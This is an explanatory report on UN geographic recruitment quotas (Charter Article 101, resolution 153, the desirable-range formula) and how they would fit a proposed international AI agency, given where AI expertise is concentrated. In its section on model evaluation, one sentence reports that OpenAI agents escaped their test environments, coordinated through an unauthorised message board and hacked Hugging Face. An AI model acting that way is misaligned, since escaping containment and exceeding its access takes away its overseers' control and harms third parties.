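# Geographic distribution quotas when AI expertise is concentrated in few countries

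## The recruitment rule and why AI strains it

Geographic distribution quotas are rules or targets by which an international organisation spreads its jobs among the nationals of its member states. The United Nations (UN) has had some version of them since 1948, and most of its agencies have their own. They would be awkward for an intergovernmental agency on artificial intelligence, because much of the world's experience with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is in the United States, China and a few other countries. No intergovernmental body yet has the power to test those models or inspect the data centres where companies train them, so the relevant precedents come from older institutions, such as the UN Secretariat, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the arms inspectorates, and from the scientific panel on AI that the UN appointed in 2026.

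### Two sentences in the Charter

Article 101(3) of the UN Charter sets the organisation's hiring rule. It makes securing "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity" the "paramount consideration" in employing staff, and then calls for "due regard" to recruiting "on as wide a geographical basis as possible". The article is in the Charter's *Chapter XV*, which covers the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff.

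The Charter plainly ranks competence above geography, but how much more it should count is unclear. The lawyer Meron (1982), in *Charter Powers of the United Nations' Secretary-General with regard to the Secretariat*, traced the drafting history and concluded that the founders wanted merit to prevail but "gave no thought to the exact relationship of merit to geography". They also did not define "geographical basis". Meron's best guess is that they wanted as many nationalities as possible. They did not consider weighting countries by population or by payments to the budget, so every later formula for allocating posts among countries is an addition to the Charter.

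Article 100 bars staff from seeking or taking instructions from any government or "any other authority external to the Organization", which would cover a former employer such as an AI company. Member states undertake not to try to influence them. An official who works on these terms is an international civil servant. A Brazilian in the Secretariat counts towards Brazil's numbers but may not act for Brazil, which raises the question of why governments should care about the numbers at all.

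Chapter XV applies to the UN's own staff, so the founders of an AI agency under a separate treaty would have to write their own clause. They could draw on many existing clauses. *Comparison of Methods of Calculating Equitable Geographical Distribution* (Bouayad-Agha and Hernández, 1996) found the same principle in the founding texts of most organisations in the UN system.

### From resolution 153 to the present

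In October 1946, nationals of three countries held 422 of the 636 internationally recruited posts at the UN Secretariat's headquarters, and 17 of the 51 member states had nobody there, according to *Application of the Principle of Equitable Geographical Distribution of the Staff* (Bryntsev, Sawe and Sibahi, 1981), a study for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's oversight body. Meron attributes this imbalance largely to the Secretary-General's need to staff the organisation at once.

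The next year, Colombia proposed a quota system based on how much each member paid into the budget. The General Assembly's Fifth Committee, which handles staff and money, rejected this by 20 votes to 19, with 7 abstentions (United Nations, 1947). It then unanimously approved a softer text from eight delegations. The Assembly adopted that text without a vote on 15 November 1947 as resolution 153 (II), according to the United Nations table of resolutions.

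In the resolution, the Assembly answered the question that Article 100 leaves open. It called geographical balance desirable "to avoid undue predominance of national practices", and so that the Secretariat could draw on the cultures and "technical competence" of all members. If people who trained in one country make up most of the staff, that country's habits become the organisation's, even when everyone is loyal to the organisation. The Assembly also declared that balance did not conflict with the priority on merit. It asked the Secretary-General to hire from countries that had no nationals on the staff and, in the same list, to review existing staff with a view to replacing those who fell short of the Charter's standards.

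Within a year, budget contributions were again used to allocate posts. Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, objected to rigid mathematical formulas, but Meron recounts that he then adopted a formula tying each country's share of posts to its share of the budget, give or take 25 per cent. No country with fewer than four nationals on the staff would count as overrepresented.

A formula based on money gave poor countries few posts, and decolonisation brought many of them into the UN. The states that joined after 1955 argued that the Charter made members equal whatever their wealth. The Soviet Union went further and demanded a Secretariat divided equally among the socialist states, the "neutralist" states, and the United States and its allies. Western delegates replied by citing the primacy of merit and Article 100. They also said that the term "geographical distribution" appeared nowhere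 in the Charter, though Meron points out that it appears in Article 23, which concerns the membership of the Security Council. In the United Nations record of the 1962 debate, the American delegate accepted that distribution needed to improve but would not sacrifice standards to speed it up.

The Assembly compromised that December by adding membership and population to the formula alongside contributions, but the argument continued. In 1969, according to another United Nations record, Romania's delegate told the Fifth Committee that the organisation could not disregard geographical balance "without serious consequences" for its functioning. By then delegates on all sides spoke of "equitable geographical distribution", the principle that staff should come from across the member states in fair proportion. The present weighting of the three factors dates from 1988. The *UN Charter* entry on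 the UN's personnel policy portal still lists Articles 100 and 101 among the provisions on human resources.

### Four devices that go by the name of quota

The word "quota" causes confusion because people use it for at least four different arrangements, which differ most in whether they are binding. Bouayad-Agha and Hernández define it as the number of posts that an organisation assigns to a member state, with an upper and a lower limit. Others use it for much stricter arrangements.

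The loosest is the desirable range, the lowest and highest number of posts that the UN considers right for a country's nationals. It doesn't reserve particular posts for any country. The UN Secretary-General's report *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018) describes the range as a guideline for recruitment priorities. The range covers only geographical posts, the ones that count towards a country's representation. In the Secretariat these are mostly professional posts on the regular budget, excluding interpreters and translators. Bouayad-Agha and Hernández found that the principle of geographical distribution applied to less than 20 per cent of occupied posts across the UN system.

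A state with no nationals in geographical posts is unrepresented, and a state below its lower limit is underrepresented, but neither label obliges the UN to appoint anyone. In 1978 the Assembly set a target that 40 per cent of vacancies in geographical posts should go to nationals of such states. Bryntsev and colleagues reported that these nationals received 21.4 per cent in 1979 and 20.8 per cent in 1980, while nationals of countries already above their upper limit received 30.7 and then 38.3 per cent. At the end of 2017 the UN would still have had to recruit 421 people to bring every state up to its range. The ranges can still count heavily against an individual applicant. Meron describes a 1969 report in which the Secretary-General took the rules to mean that recruiters should pass over candidates from overrepresented countries unless the case was exceptional.

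A reserved post is one that only nationals of a given state may fill. The UN has had these more in practice than in law. In 1946 Secretary-General Trygve Lie accepted an understanding among the five great powers about which of them would supply which assistant secretaries-general, but Meron distinguishes such a gentleman's agreement from a statutory duty. The General Assembly has since told the Secretary-General to treat no post as the "exclusive preserve" of any state or group of states. A reserved post would bind an AI agency if its founders put it in the treaty; otherwise it would last as long as the powers concerned insisted on it.

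A nationality limit caps how many people may come from one country. The UN's AI panel has a limit of two. The 1950 statute of the UN refugee agency requires the High Commissioner to appoint a deputy of a different nationality. Once a country has filled its places, its other candidates are ineligible, however good they are. But a limit doesn't guarantee places for anyone else, so a panel could respect a limit of two and still have no African members.

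Allotting seats by regional group guarantees representation to a region, though not to a particular country. The best-known example is the election of the Security Council's non-permanent members, in which the General Assembly has followed a fixed regional pattern since the 1960s. The United Nations repertory of Charter practice treats the role of the regional groups in these elections as a question of "equitable geographical distribution" under Article 23. In practice, a candidate from the wrong region cannot take the seat. Regional allotment is used for councils and committees. For staff posts, Bouayad-Agha and Hernández found a regional quota in only one organisation, the Universal Postal Union.

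### What an AI agency would do all day

It is uncertain whether governments will create such an agency, but the idea has advanced quickly. In September 2026 a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). That month the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In November the outgoing Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree by the following year on a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

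One intergovernmental AI body already exists on paper, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It has a Council and a Secretariat, and its membership soon reached 37, without the United States, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards office in China. Its main work is training, technical cooperation and help for developing countries. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards. Neither account mentions testing frontier models or inspecting data centres.

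A body with stronger powers might have four main jobs, and they call for quite different people.

Evaluating models is the task that most needs experience of frontier AI. Evaluators must devise tests that reveal what a model can do, notice when a good score is misleading, and keep the model contained during testing. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) relates a case described by the UN's scientific panel, in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a leading developer can lose control of its own test, an agency would want people who have run such tests before, and few places offer that experience.

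Much of the work of inspecting data centres would be counting chips, reading power and network records, and comparing the results with what the operator declared. Electrical engineers and auditors from many countries could learn to do this. But an inspection team also needs someone who can tell a large training run from ordinary computing, and that person probably needs to have worked on such a run.

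Writing technical rules takes lawyers, standards specialists and negotiators. Frontier experience matters for some parts of this work, such as setting a threshold that developers cannot easily evade. It matters least for advising governments. A ministry deciding how to use AI in its hospitals will often get more help from an adviser who knows its laws, languages and budget than from one who has trained a very large model.

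The difficulty therefore falls unevenly across the organisation. An agency could reach a respectable geographical balance overall through its lawyers and advisers while leaving evaluation to nationals of two or three countries. The predominance of national practices that worried the Assembly in 1947 would then remain in the team whose findings matter most. Resolution 153 called for better distribution "within the various Departments", which is a more demanding standard than a balanced total.

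### Competence, legitimacy, representation, security

When the Assembly declared in 1947 that balance and merit did not conflict, it assumed that most countries had enough qualified people and that the Secretariat had not yet looked for them. The resolution blamed the existing imbalance on "unavoidable difficulties" of the start-up period. The Assembly's assumption was reasonable for economists and administrators, but it may be false, at least for now, for people who have built or tested frontier models. If it is false, the two sentences of Article 101(3) do conflict.

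The Charter puts competence before geographic distribution. This priority matters at an AI agency because an evaluator who misses a dangerous capability has failed at the job, regardless of her nationality.

Legitimacy means that governments accept the findings, including governments whose companies come out badly. Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). A staff drawn mostly from a few companies in a few countries would invite that complaint.

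Representation of the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, overlaps with legitimacy but is a separate aim. An agency could recruit from thirty European and East Asian countries and look international, yet have almost nobody from the places least able to protect themselves. In November Guterres pointed to countries' unequal ability to deal with AI's dangers and said that those exposed should have a voice in decisions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Countries agree little on what role the UN itself should play. Two days after his remarks, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*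 (2026).

Article 101(3) does not include security among its aims for recruitment. Evaluators and inspectors might see unreleased models, undisclosed software flaws and the layout of guarded sites. If the agency's founders copied Article 100 into their treaty, staff could not take instructions from their governments. But that article has no specific rule on keeping secrets, and a government that hosts a leading AI company may want more than a promise of independence before it gives the agency's staff access. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council in September that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

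Many of the engineers an evaluation team would most want are American or Chinese, but each government has security reasons to keep the other's nationals away from its companies' models. Hiring from third countries would ease this problem and could also help with representation, but the agency would have far fewer experienced candidates to choose from.

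## Counting where AI expertise is held

The number of experienced candidates an agency could find outside the United States and China depends on how one assigns people to countries. The UN uses nationality to measure a country's representation. People who study AI talent can rarely do the same, because conference papers and professional profiles list universities and employers but not nationality. They instead count researchers by the country where they work or where they earned their first degree, and the choice makes a large difference to the results.

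### Workplace, first degree and passport

The biggest recent count of leading researchers is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026. It defines a top researcher as anyone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and the Carnegie Endowment traced the careers of more than 10,000 of them. Of those, 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, while 57 per cent had earned their first degree in China and only 13 per cent in the United States.

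The career histories came from OpenReview, the conference's submission platform, where researchers enter their own details (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). People who keep a full profile there may differ from the 60 per cent of authors outside the sample.

City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives a lower figure, about 37 per cent, for the share of the world's top researchers based in China. The figure comes from The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* (2026), which analysed the same conference and put 37 per cent of top researchers in Chinese organisations and 32 per cent in American ones. To study their education, The Economist traced almost 4,000 authors from a random sample of 600 papers and found that 51 per cent had started out at Chinese universities. The numbers on its chart of countries add up to about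 5,760, close to the number of accepted papers, so the 37 per cent probably counts one lead author per paper. That would help to explain why it differs from the Carnegie figure.

On either count, two countries employ about 70 to 75 per cent of the group, and most of the rest work in a few other rich countries. The Economist's chart shows 244 researchers in South Korea, 230 in Britain, 210 in Germany and 157 in Singapore. India has 28, Brazil, Chile and Colombia have three each, and Kenya and South Africa, the only African countries listed, have one each.

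Direct figures on citizenship are rare, but the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* has some for new graduates of American universities. The Council judged 154 of 2,320 academic fields relevant to AI, a broad definition that includes chemical engineering. In 2022, people without US citizenship earned 59 per cent of the doctorates in those fields but only 11 per cent of the bachelor's degrees. These graduates aren't top researchers in the NeurIPS sense, and the figures don't give their home countries. Still, the figures suggest that an American bachelor's degree is a reasonable guide to nationality and an American doctorate is a bad one.

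A reasonable proxy can still mislead when people forget it is a proxy. MacroPolo, the think tank that began the NeurIPS counts and closed in 2025, classed researchers as top-tier, or roughly the best 20 per cent, if the conference accepted their papers. Its *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reported that 42 per cent of these researchers in 2022 were "foreign nationals" working in another country. But the tracker inferred origin from undergraduate degrees and held no data on nationality. Data of this kind would count a Kenyan who took a first degree in Britain and then went home to work in Nairobi as a Briton who had emigrated. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) repeats the 42 per cent figure as the share of top-tier research that "migrates abroad".

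*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed about 540 AI researchers who gave both their region of residence and their region of origin. Only 18 per cent lived in Asia, but 49 per cent came from there. For Europe, both shares were about 33 per cent. One respondent lived in Africa and four came from there.

### Broader counts and the case of India

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, covers a much wider group than NeurIPS authors. It uses the data firm Zeki's count of "AI authors and inventors", whom Zeki identifies from research papers, data repositories and new models. In 2025 Zeki found 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Its data leave out China, so there is no figure to compare the United States with China, its main rival.

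Another data firm, Digital Science, does cover both countries. It counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Zeki's total for the United States is almost sixteen times as large. A year earlier, Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reported Digital Science's count for China as 30,000. Including or excluding students could explain much of the difference between the firm's two counts for China, since The Economist reports that students make up 47 per cent of the Chinese cohort.

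India's position depends almost entirely on how AI expertise is defined. It comes second on Zeki's list, and Indian researchers wrote about 10 per cent of all AI publications in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). Yet India employed only about 0.5 per cent of the researchers on The Economist's chart, and the Carnegie Endowment found no Indian institution among the leaders in either 2022 or 2025. An agency would find India one of the best places in the world to recruit engineers who could learn to audit a data centre, but it would find very few people there who had already published at the top conference.

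### Who is moving

Such counts also date quickly. The most quoted figure on movement, from Stanford HAI, is that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. The same report's mobility section measures net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, averaged over twelve months. Net flow to the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, so the country was still gaining people, though very slowly. Because Zeki looks for talent outside China, its data may also miss much of the movement between the two largest talent pools.

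The Carnegie Endowment reports a far larger American gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and a Chinese loss of 1,729. Each figure is roughly the number of people in Carnegie's sample who now work in the country minus the number who took a first degree there. The figures add up moves made over whole careers, so they don't contradict the small annual flow in the Stanford data.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) found in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that most had. They followed up MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, of whom 100 had taken a first degree in China and were working at American institutions that year. By December 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. The sample is small, and Sheehan and Zhuang call the first degree "a rough proxy" for origin.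 The sample also leaves out younger people who never left China. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, 69 per cent of researchers with Chinese first degrees worked in China in 2025, up from 57 per cent three years earlier.

The American pool is therefore fairly stable, while the Chinese one is growing mainly because fewer graduates leave. In 2022 the United States still led in the count by workplace, with 46 per cent to China's 27, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan and Zhuang, writing for the same organisation about the same conference, give 42 and 28. A difference of a few points between two of these studies should carry little weight, but the reversal since 2022 is too large to be explained by such discrepancies.

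Scientists in other fields also move after their doctorates, so a count of expertise can't assume that people stay in the country where they trained. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) tracks people with American doctorates across the sciences, using the affiliations on their papers for up to fifteen years after they graduate.

### Experience that papers don't record

The Carnegie Endowment defends its sample by arguing that NeurIPS includes the people most likely to make new advances in the technology. That may be true of research ideas, but an accepted paper is weak evidence that its author has trained, tested or protected a very large model, which is the experience an agency would be short of.

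The people who build the leading AI models and the people who write the leading papers increasingly work in different kinds of organizations. Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and academia produced one, according to Stanford HAI, which relies on a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. But companies contributed only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the training code, so outsiders can't make up for their lack of experience by reading.

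Conference counts probably also overstate China's expertise relative to that of the United States. The Economist itself points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, that China's habit of releasing models openly may encourage publication, and that leading American talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive laboratories. The United States has a clearer lead when notable models are counted instead. American institutions helped produce 50 of those released in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones five, while Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42. By this measure, experience is concentrated in companies even more than in countries, though "notable" is loosely defined and includes models well short of the frontier.

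The results also depend on the cut-off for a "top" researcher. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and about four times as many in 2025, at a broadly similar acceptance rate, so the group these studies count as elite has grown with the field. A stricter definition can change the ranking. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 25 per cent of the upper-tier work at the 2018 conference but only about 9 per cent of the work chosen for oral presentation, the most elite tier. Those figures are long out of date, but each country's share may still depend on how narrowly the elite is defined.

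The companies' own staff lists would be better evidence, but the available data are patchy. Between 60 and 90 per cent of the AI professionals at Google, Microsoft, IBM, Meta and Amazon work in the United States, according to Zhang (2025), but this doesn't show where they come from. According to a leaked staff list, half of the researchers at the "superintelligence lab" Meta set up in 2025 were from China. The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but this group included marketing and design staff as well as researchers. For comparison, about 35 per cent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree. None of these figures is a count of nationals, but together they make it very likely that people who grew up elsewhere hold a good part of the frontier experience in American companies.

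The best-studied Chinese company is DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised its American rivals in January 2025. According to The Economist, none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China, and Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* likewise describes the team as educated entirely in China. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad, but is also winning back people who spent years in American institutions. Chinese citizens therefore probably make up a much larger share of the people with frontier experience in China than American citizens do in the United States.

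Some researchers who publish papers later join companies. Of the 87 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still in the United States, 41 worked for companies, and many of them had moved there from universities since 2019. Conference authorship is therefore a fair guide to who might be able to do frontier work, but a poor guide to who has done it.

Experience of securing models is even harder to count. Stanford HAI records the specialisms of the authors and inventors it counts, and Saudi Arabia has the highest share in security, privacy and cryptography, at 15 per cent. But this share is a poor guide to where an agency should first look for people who know how to keep a frontier model from being stolen.

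### One researcher, four counts

Take a researcher with an Indian passport, a first degree from Delhi, an American doctorate and a job at an AI laboratory in London.

| What one counts | Country credited | Who counts this way |
|---|---|---|
| Passport | India | The UN, when it measures representation |
| First degree | India | Carnegie Endowment, for a researcher's origin |
| Doctorate | United States | Council of Economic Advisers, for the supply of graduates |
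| Workplace | United Kingdom | Carnegie Endowment, for where talent works |

Her passport and first degree are from the same country only because she studied at home. If she had taken her first degree in Singapore, the Carnegie method would count her as Singaporean by origin, while the UN would still count her as Indian. Her workplace is also ambiguous if the laboratory is Google DeepMind, because a count by parent company would credit her to the United States. Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's research under Google in its tallies of organisations.

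Recruiters can meet a rule based on passports more easily than figures on where researchers work suggest. Of the 675 researchers in a sample from NeurIPS 2019, 59 per cent worked at American institutions, and 11 per cent of those, about 44 people, had taken a first degree in India, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. MacroPolo reported that nearly all the Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, so a search confined to India would have found almost nobody. Even by 2022, only about a fifth were staying to work in India.

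Counting AI experts by passport gives countries of origin a smaller total than counting them by where they earned their first degree, because some emigrants change nationality. India doesn't allow dual citizenship, and China doesn't recognise it. An engineer from Chennai who becomes an American citizen therefore moves from India's total to that of the United States. Emigrants who still count towards their country of origin under a passport rule will tend to have left recently and are likely to have less experience than those who left twenty years ago.

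Emigration also doesn't help every region equally. Including emigrants greatly enlarges the supply of Indian candidates. For Africa, the survey that found one researcher living there found only four of African origin, out of about 540, so an agency could search the whole diaspora and still struggle to fill several senior evaluation posts with Africans. The survey wasn't designed to measure this, and four people are too few for any estimate, but The Economist's two African entries also suggest a small pool.

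If the agency hires the researcher from London, India's count rises by one, and the agency gains someone who knows how a London laboratory tests its models and how an American university trains its students. She may have left India at 22 and never dealt with an Indian ministry, hospital or data centre. Her languages and schooling would still be useful, and she might notice dangers that a colleague from California would miss. But her nationality does little to further the General Assembly's aim of keeping one country's practices from dominating, since an evaluation team with members of twelve nationalities could still have learned its methods in the same three companies.

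The agency could instead require candidates to have worked recently in the country they would represent. This would secure the local experience, but from a much smaller group, and every appointment would take a scarce specialist away from home. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, the pull of foreign technology hubs already weakens AI development in the countries that people leave. An agency headquartered in Geneva or Vienna would be another such hub.

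## Setting national shares for a small technical agency

The UN's formula for national shares is based only on a country's membership, its population and the part of the budget it owes, so it ignores expertise. The founders of an AI agency would probably start from this formula anyway, because several UN agencies have copied it. It produces sensible numbers for a Secretariat with thousands of geographical posts, but strange ones for an agency with 300.

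### From base figure to range

The UN starts the calculation with the base figure, which is the total number of geographical posts rounded down to the nearest hundred. The UN reported in 2018 that the base figure was 2,700 when the present system began in 1988 and 3,600 at the end of 2017.

The UN shares 40 per cent of these posts equally among the members, 5 per cent in proportion to population, and 55 per cent in proportion to the scale of assessments, the table that fixes what fraction of the regular budget each member owes. A country's portions add up to its midpoint:

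midpoint = (0.40 × B ÷ M) + (0.05 × B × p) + (0.55 × B × c)

B is the base figure, M the number of members, p the country's fraction of the members' total population and c its fraction of the budget. All the members' midpoints add up to B.

In 2014, the midpoint of China's range was 140.38 posts, according to the United Nations' *Overview of human resources management reforms* (2014). Membership accounted for 7.25 of them, population for 34.03 and budget contributions for 99.10. The range extends 15 per cent either side of the midpoint, which gave China a range of 119 to 161 posts. It had 71 nationals in geographical posts and was therefore underrepresented, 48 short of the bottom of its range.

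The limits are meant to give the Secretary-General some flexibility and stop the midpoint from becoming a rigid goal. For a small country, 15 per cent of the midpoint would be only about one post. The General Assembly therefore required the range to extend at least 4.8 posts either side of the midpoint and the upper limit to be at least 14. Kenya, with a midpoint of 8.61 in 2014, had a range of 4 to 14. Without these minimums, its range would have been 7 to 10.

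The figure of 4.8 comes from the size of the UN in 1988, when 40 per cent of 2,700 posts, divided among 159 members, was 6.8 each. Subtracting 2, the minimum lower limit the Assembly had set in the 1970s, leaves 4.8. Adding 4.8 to 6.8 would have made the minimum upper limit about 12, but the Assembly chose 14.

Both minimums stayed the same until the end of 2023, and the UN now recalculates the limits every year. With a base figure of 5,100 and 193 members, the same calculation gives 8.6 instead of 4.8. That fits Kenya's range of 5 to 22 in October 2024, as reported in the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025).

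### Why the weights have not moved since 1988

The Assembly added membership and population to the formula in 1962 and changed the weights repeatedly over the next 25 years. In 1986 it asked for new calculations that would bring the weights of membership and contributions closer to parity, distribute the population posts in direct proportion to population, and tie the base figure to the actual number of posts. The present weights date from December 1987 and still allocate more posts by contributions than by membership.

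The United Nations lists attempts to revise the system since then, none of which changed the weights. Secretaries-General proposed options in 1991, 2002, 2004, 2005, 2010 and 2012, including new weights, a fourth factor for countries that supply peacekeeping troops, a wider choice of posts to count, and weighting posts by salary. In 1993 a working group of the Fifth Committee could not agree on any conclusions. Reports in 2014 and 2016 proposed only to update the minimums.

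Much of the deadlock probably arises because the midpoints add up to the base figure, so any new weighting takes posts from some states and gives them to others. One proposal in the 2018 report would have raised the weight of membership to 55 per cent and cut that of contributions to 40. At the 300-post agency, this would lower the American midpoint from about 38 to 28, while a very small state would gain less than a quarter of a post. The few states that lost posts would know exactly what they were losing and would be paying much of the budget.

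The reform that passed in April 2023 did not change the weights. It extended the ranges to all professional posts on the regular budget except language posts, including those in peacekeeping operations and special political missions, and required a review every five years, according to the United Nations' *Sending 5 Drafts to General Assembly, Fifth Committee Approves First Human Resources*. The extension added 1,289 posts, an increase of about a third. A larger base figure raises every midpoint, so no delegation had to accept a lower one. The European Union's speaker called the reform "nothing short of historic", and the American delegate said the committee had been deadlocking on the subject for years. If the UN's experience is a guide, the weights that an AI agency's founders choose could last for decades.

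### The formula with 300 posts

Suppose that all 193 UN members join the 300-post agency, that they fund it on the UN scale and that every post is geographical. Membership then accounts for 120 posts, contributions for 165 and population for 15. Each state gets 0.62 of a post for being a member. The United States, which owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, gets another 36.3 for its contribution. On the scale for 2025 to 2027, China owes about 20 per cent, the United Kingdom about 4 and India about 1.1. Rounding these figures makes little difference, because a tenth of a percentage point equals only a sixth of a post.

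| Country | Membership | Population | Contribution | Midpoint | Range with the 1988 minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36.3 | 37.6 | 32–43 |
| China | 0.6 | 2.6 | 33.0 | 36.2 | 31–42 |
| United Kingdom | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 3–14 |
| India | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 0–14 |
| Kenya | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0–14 |
| Tuvalu | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0–14 |

The midpoints are small but reasonable. The ranges, however, are too wide to prevent a few countries from filling the agency. An upper limit of at least 14 for each of 193 states adds up to at least 2,702 posts, about nine times the agency's 300. Twenty-one countries could hold 14 posts each, or 294 in total, without any of them counting as overrepresented.

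The lower limits fail too, because a state whose midpoint is below 4.8 has a lower limit below zero and so can never count as underrepresented. To get above 4.8, a state must owe roughly 2.5 per cent of the budget or have a population like India's, and even India's lower limit is only 0.3, which rounds to zero. Only six of the largest payers could ever be underrepresented: the United States, China, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France. A rule that the Assembly adopted to widen recruitment would therefore press the agency to hire more people from the countries that already have most of the experts or most of the money. Kenya could still count as unrepresented, but only until the agency hired one Kenyan, even a junior lawyer.

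Updating the minimums, as the UN now does, makes things worse. The calculation that gives 8.6 posts at the Secretariat gives 0.62 minus 2 at the agency, a negative number. If the agency dropped the minimums and kept only the 15 per cent, Kenya's range would run from 0.7 to 0.9 of a post. Both ends round to one person, which is the kind of rigid target the limits were supposed to prevent.

The formula provides even less guidance for a single team. In an evaluation team of 60, membership would give each country an eighth of a post.

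At their midpoints, the United States and China would each have about 12 per cent of the agency's staff. The UN counts staff by nationality, and a researcher's first degree is a better guide to nationality than their workplace. Of the leading researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's count, only 13 per cent took a first degree in the United States, almost exactly the American share of posts, while 57 per cent took one in China, nearly five times the Chinese share. The formula seems to cut both countries severely only when researchers are counted by workplace, because the two countries together employ about three-quarters of them. If the agency hired in proportion to the available talent, Chinese nationals, far more than Americans, would exceed their range.

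The near match for the United States is a coincidence. China's midpoint was 4 per cent of the base figure in 2014, about 9.5 per cent in October 2024, and would be 12 per cent on the current scale. Its share of posts tripled because its share of the budget rose, regardless of how many AI researchers it had.

### If the United States stayed out

The United States is not a member of the new Shanghai-based AI organisation, and it might not join an agency with stronger powers either. Without the United States, the remaining 192 states would each have to pay 28 per cent more to keep the agency at 300 posts.

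China would then owe about 26 per cent of the budget, and its midpoint would rise from 36 to 46, with a range of 39 to 52. China would gain a quarter of the posts that the formula had assigned to the United States. Britain's midpoint would rise from 7.3 to 9.2, and India's would stay below 6. Kenya and Tuvalu would gain almost nothing. If the agency capped each member's contribution at 22 per cent, as the UN does, China's midpoint would be about 40.

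If the other members refused to pay more, the agency would shrink to about 234 posts. China's midpoint would stay at about 36 posts, so its share would still rise to about 15 per cent. Japan, the next largest payer, owes about a third as much as China. The Assembly's old worry that one country's practices would predominate would then apply mainly to China.

Excluding Americans would rule out fewer candidates than counts of researchers by workplace suggest. If the treaty admitted only nationals of member states, the Indian, Chinese and European researchers who work in California would remain eligible. Losing American money and access to American companies' models would harm the agency much more than losing American candidates.

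A large contributor can also do damage by remaining a member but not paying. The formula uses what a state owes, whether or not it pays, so a member in arrears keeps its full range even though the organisation may have no money to hire anyone. At the end of 2025, members had left a record $1.57 billion of the UN's regular budget unpaid, and China's delegate blamed "the substantial arrears of the largest contributor", according to the United Nations' *Amid Record UN Cash-Flow Challenges, Budget Committee Begins Resumed Session*.

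The formula starts to work better with fewer members. With 37 member states, as the Shanghai organisation had soon after its founding, membership alone would be worth 3.2 posts to each state. Even so, upper limits of 14 posts per state would add up to 518.

### Other ways to share out the posts

The World Health Organization (WHO) fixed this problem in 2002 by using the UN's weights but expressing the minimums as percentages of its own posts, according to WHO's *Representation of developing countries in the Secretariat* (2002). The range had to extend at least 0.1778 per cent of all posts on either side of the midpoint, and the upper limit had to be at least 0.51852 per cent. Those percentages are 4.8 and 14 divided by 2,700. At the 300-post agency, they come to 0.53 and 1.56 posts.

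This version makes the ranges usable. India would be underrepresented with three nationals and overrepresented with seven. The midpoints are the same, so the same countries benefit, and small countries still gain little. In WHO's calculation, which covered 1,450 posts, 154 countries shared the minimum range of 1 to 8. Forty-six countries, almost all of them developing, had no nationals on the staff. WHO also found that giving more weight to population would make little difference to most developing countries.

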